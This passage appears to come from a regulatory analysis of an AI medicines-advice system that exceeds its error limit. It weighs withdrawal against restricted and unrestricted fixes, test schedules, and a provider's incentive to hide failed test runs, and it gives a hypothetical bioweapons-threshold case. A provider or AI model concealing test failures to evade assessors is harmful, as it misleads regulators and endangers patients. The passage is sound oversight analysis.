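| 1% | 4,725 | 2,700 | 450 |

Withdrawing the system is safer than an unrestricted fix unless more than 0.55% of the patients left without answers make a dangerous mistake. Withdrawal is safer than a restricted fix only if fewer than 0.05% do, which would make patients on their own at least as reliable as pharmacists. The regulator should therefore probably choose the restricted fix.

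The restriction brings the system's own error rate down to 0.05%, within the new limit. If the EU's 15-day deadline applied, the provider could meet it with the restricted version and take longer to repair the full one. Twelve pharmacists could mark a 17,000-question test in those 15 working days, and a system with a 0.05% error rate would pass about 77% of the time. If it failed, the regulator could then withdraw it.

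The plan depends on the system recognising the risky questions. If it misses one in five of them and answers those itself, its error rate rises to just over 0.10%, which is above the limit again. The assessor should therefore test how reliably the system identifies risky questions, as well as the answers it gives.

The provider would lose about €1 million of profit over the 90 days, far less than the €20 million expected cost of falsifying, so it would have little reason to hide the failure. But it would still earn almost €100,000 for each extra day the restricted version ran. Permission to use that version should therefore end on day 90 unless the repaired system has passed its own test, and the provider should pay for the extra pharmacists in the meantime.

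A different kind of failure could justify immediate withdrawal. If a hosted model exceeded a threshold for biological weapons, and 90 more days of use carried a one in 10,000 chance of an attack costing €1 trillion, the expected cost would be €100 million. The true chance could easily be ten times higher, and repairing the model later would not reverse the harm. If the provider of the medicines system had hidden failed test runs, the regulator could not rely on its account of which questions were dangerous, and should instead withdraw the system until an independent assessor had checked that account.
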